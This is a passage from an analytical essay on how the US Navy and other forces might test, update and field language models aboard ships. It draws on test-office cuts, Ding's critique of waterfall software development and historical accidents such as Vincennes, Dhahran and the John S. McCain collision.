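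DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reports that the Navy also plans to set up an AI War Council by the end of 2026. The council will pre-authorize wartime changes to the rules for deploying AI. It makes sense to decide in peacetime which stages a ship may skip in war, as long as the council also decides which stages are mandatory and when the ship must complete any it skipped.

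MeriTalk reports that the Navy plans to adopt at least five AI capabilities by the same date. It describes the strategy as a five-step cycle in which testing comes in the last step, together with use, although lessons feed into the next round. The Navy's chief technology officer wants staff who can get "a touchdown, not a first down" in three months, according to GovCIO Media's *Navy CTO*. The torque model would need more time than that.

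Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, has been more cautious. In September he opened a centre in Virginia to train sailors on robotic and autonomous systems and to prepare those systems before they reach the fleet. He said that "a prototype is not combat power" and that a trained sailor and a reliable system are both necessary (Ceder, *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat*, 2026). Such a centre could also run bench tests and classroom exercises for language models.

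### Fewer people to oversee tests

Ships cannot count on the Pentagon's independent testers to do this work. Their office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the testing of major weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts there, citing an internal review that found redundant functions, according to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025).

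GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorized civilian posts before the order, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. The naval warfare team fell from 15 posts to 6, then rose to 8. The office cut the programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, but each civilian post now covers nearly four programmes instead of three. Members of Congress cite the same audit in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) but give 126 civilian posts before the cuts, so the size of the reduction depends on the count used.

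Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some of the remaining staff now oversee programmes in fields they do not know well. In February, according to the letter, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's faster purchasing routes. A commercial language model would probably also arrive by a fast route, so a captain should ask who tested it and for which tasks.

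### Accidents that begin in the software contract

Testing and careful crews may both come too late to influence the most important safety decisions. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that designers make these decisions before equipment enters service, while HRO researchers and Perrow's followers study organizations only afterward. One study of military aviation mishaps that Ding cites found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions were made at the concept stage.

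Ding blames the "waterfall" method, in which contractors write requirements, design the software, build it and test it in sequence. Users see it near the end, when changes are expensive. Developers therefore miss confusing controls and hazards that arise from how people use the system, and leave known faults in place.

| Case | Contact between users and developers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis on *Vincennes*, 1988 | An engineer with combat experience asked for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but lost the argument | The crew reported a climbing airliner as descending and shot it down, killing 290 people |
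| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Specialists had a fix for a timing error but gave it low priority, because they doubted that crews would run the computer for long without restarting it | Patriot failed to stop a missile that killed 28 soldiers |
| Patriot in Iraq, 2003 | Exercises had exposed poor identification of friendly aircraft, but nobody fixed it properly | Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets |
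| *John S. McCain*, 2017 | The Navy's experts on the design of controls had no part in modernizing the steering system | The ship collided with a tanker and ten sailors died |
| Kabul airlift, 2021 | The Air Force's own developers, Kessel Run, worked with users throughout | They fixed an overloaded planning tool within 12 hours |

Dhahran is Ding's strongest case because the fault was well understood and a fix existed, so neither unforeseen interactions nor a poor safety culture explains it well. *McCain* is awkward for HRO theory for a different reason. HRO researchers praise experienced operators who depart from procedure when they see a reason to, but when the captain used backup mode to avoid the system's faults, he also removed a safeguard.

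Ding concedes that the accidents had several causes and that Kabul was a single operation in which a software fault would have done less harm. Like the Berkeley researchers, Ding chose cases with known outcomes. A fuller test would include waterfall systems that worked well and frequently updated ones that failed.

The argument fits general-purpose models well because their developers train them before sailors can give any input. A crew can still report errors to the developer at every stage. But frequent corrections, which Ding recommends, conflict with the need to keep the model unchanged while the ship gathers evidence. The Navy could reduce this conflict by seldom changing the model itself and more often updating the software around it, such as the document search, the screen and the filters that reject impossible values. Even small updates need a trial. At Kabul, the developers first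 tested their changes in a digital staging area, while liaison officers asked users what they needed.

The Navy should also keep half of its test questions secret from the developer. A model trained on the questions could score well on them without improving at anything else.

### Running a model without its maker

Some forces would have no developer to call. They might download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, or steal the parameters of a private one. A US ship that ran its model offline, as Babick recommends, would be in a similar position until it could ask for help.

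A force with a downloaded model may at least have the developer's published test results. With stolen weights it may have none, and it may not know whether the copy is complete or whether someone has altered it. Either way, it would have to write its own bench tests, which takes experts who know the right answers.

The force would also find rare faults slowly. If a fault shows up once in 100,000 answers, a ship that asks 200 questions a day will meet it after about 500 days on average. A developer whose customers ask a million similar questions a day would see it about ten times a day, though the developer would learn of the fault only if someone noticed and reported it. The developer's later fixes would not reach a stolen copy. The force would always be in the position of the Patriot crew at Dhahran, which was running faulty software after specialists had written the correction. Its own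 engineers could retrain the model, but the result would be a new version with no track record.

The isolation has one benefit: nobody can replace the model without the crew's knowledge. Its users could learn its faults over several years, much as sailors learned the faults of the arresting gear.

In 1987 Rochlin and colleagues considered the Soviet Union, which was fitting out a large carrier but had no tradition of flying from one. Its navy was more rigid than the American one and gave enlisted sailors far less training on the job. The researchers estimated that it would need at least several workups, of perhaps two or three years each, to approach Western numbers of aircraft and flights, and that some people would die in the process unless it was remarkably lucky. They doubted that it would match American operations before the end of the century, even if it mastered the technology.

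The forecast was hardly tested, because the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. According to an editors' note to the article, the first Soviet nuclear-powered carrier, laid down in 1988, was never finished. Two conventionally powered carriers were then being fitted out. China acquired the unfinished *Varyag* and commissioned it as *Liaoning* in 2012, while *Admiral Kuznetsov* served in the Russian navy. On its first combat deployment, off Syria in late 2016, *Kuznetsov* lost two jets within a month, both after trouble with its arresting gear.

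This is consistent with the forecast but weak evidence for it. Russia had little money for flying in the 1990s, which may explain its slow progress as much as the difficulty of learning does. *Truman* also lost a jet to its arresting gear in 2025, despite decades of American experience.

A force with a copied model could learn some things faster than the Soviet navy did, because it could run thousands of copies ashore and ask the model the same question a million times. A navy with a new carrier has to practise on a real deck. But the force's crew would still need months at sea to learn when to reject the model's advice, and it could not copy that experience along with the weights.
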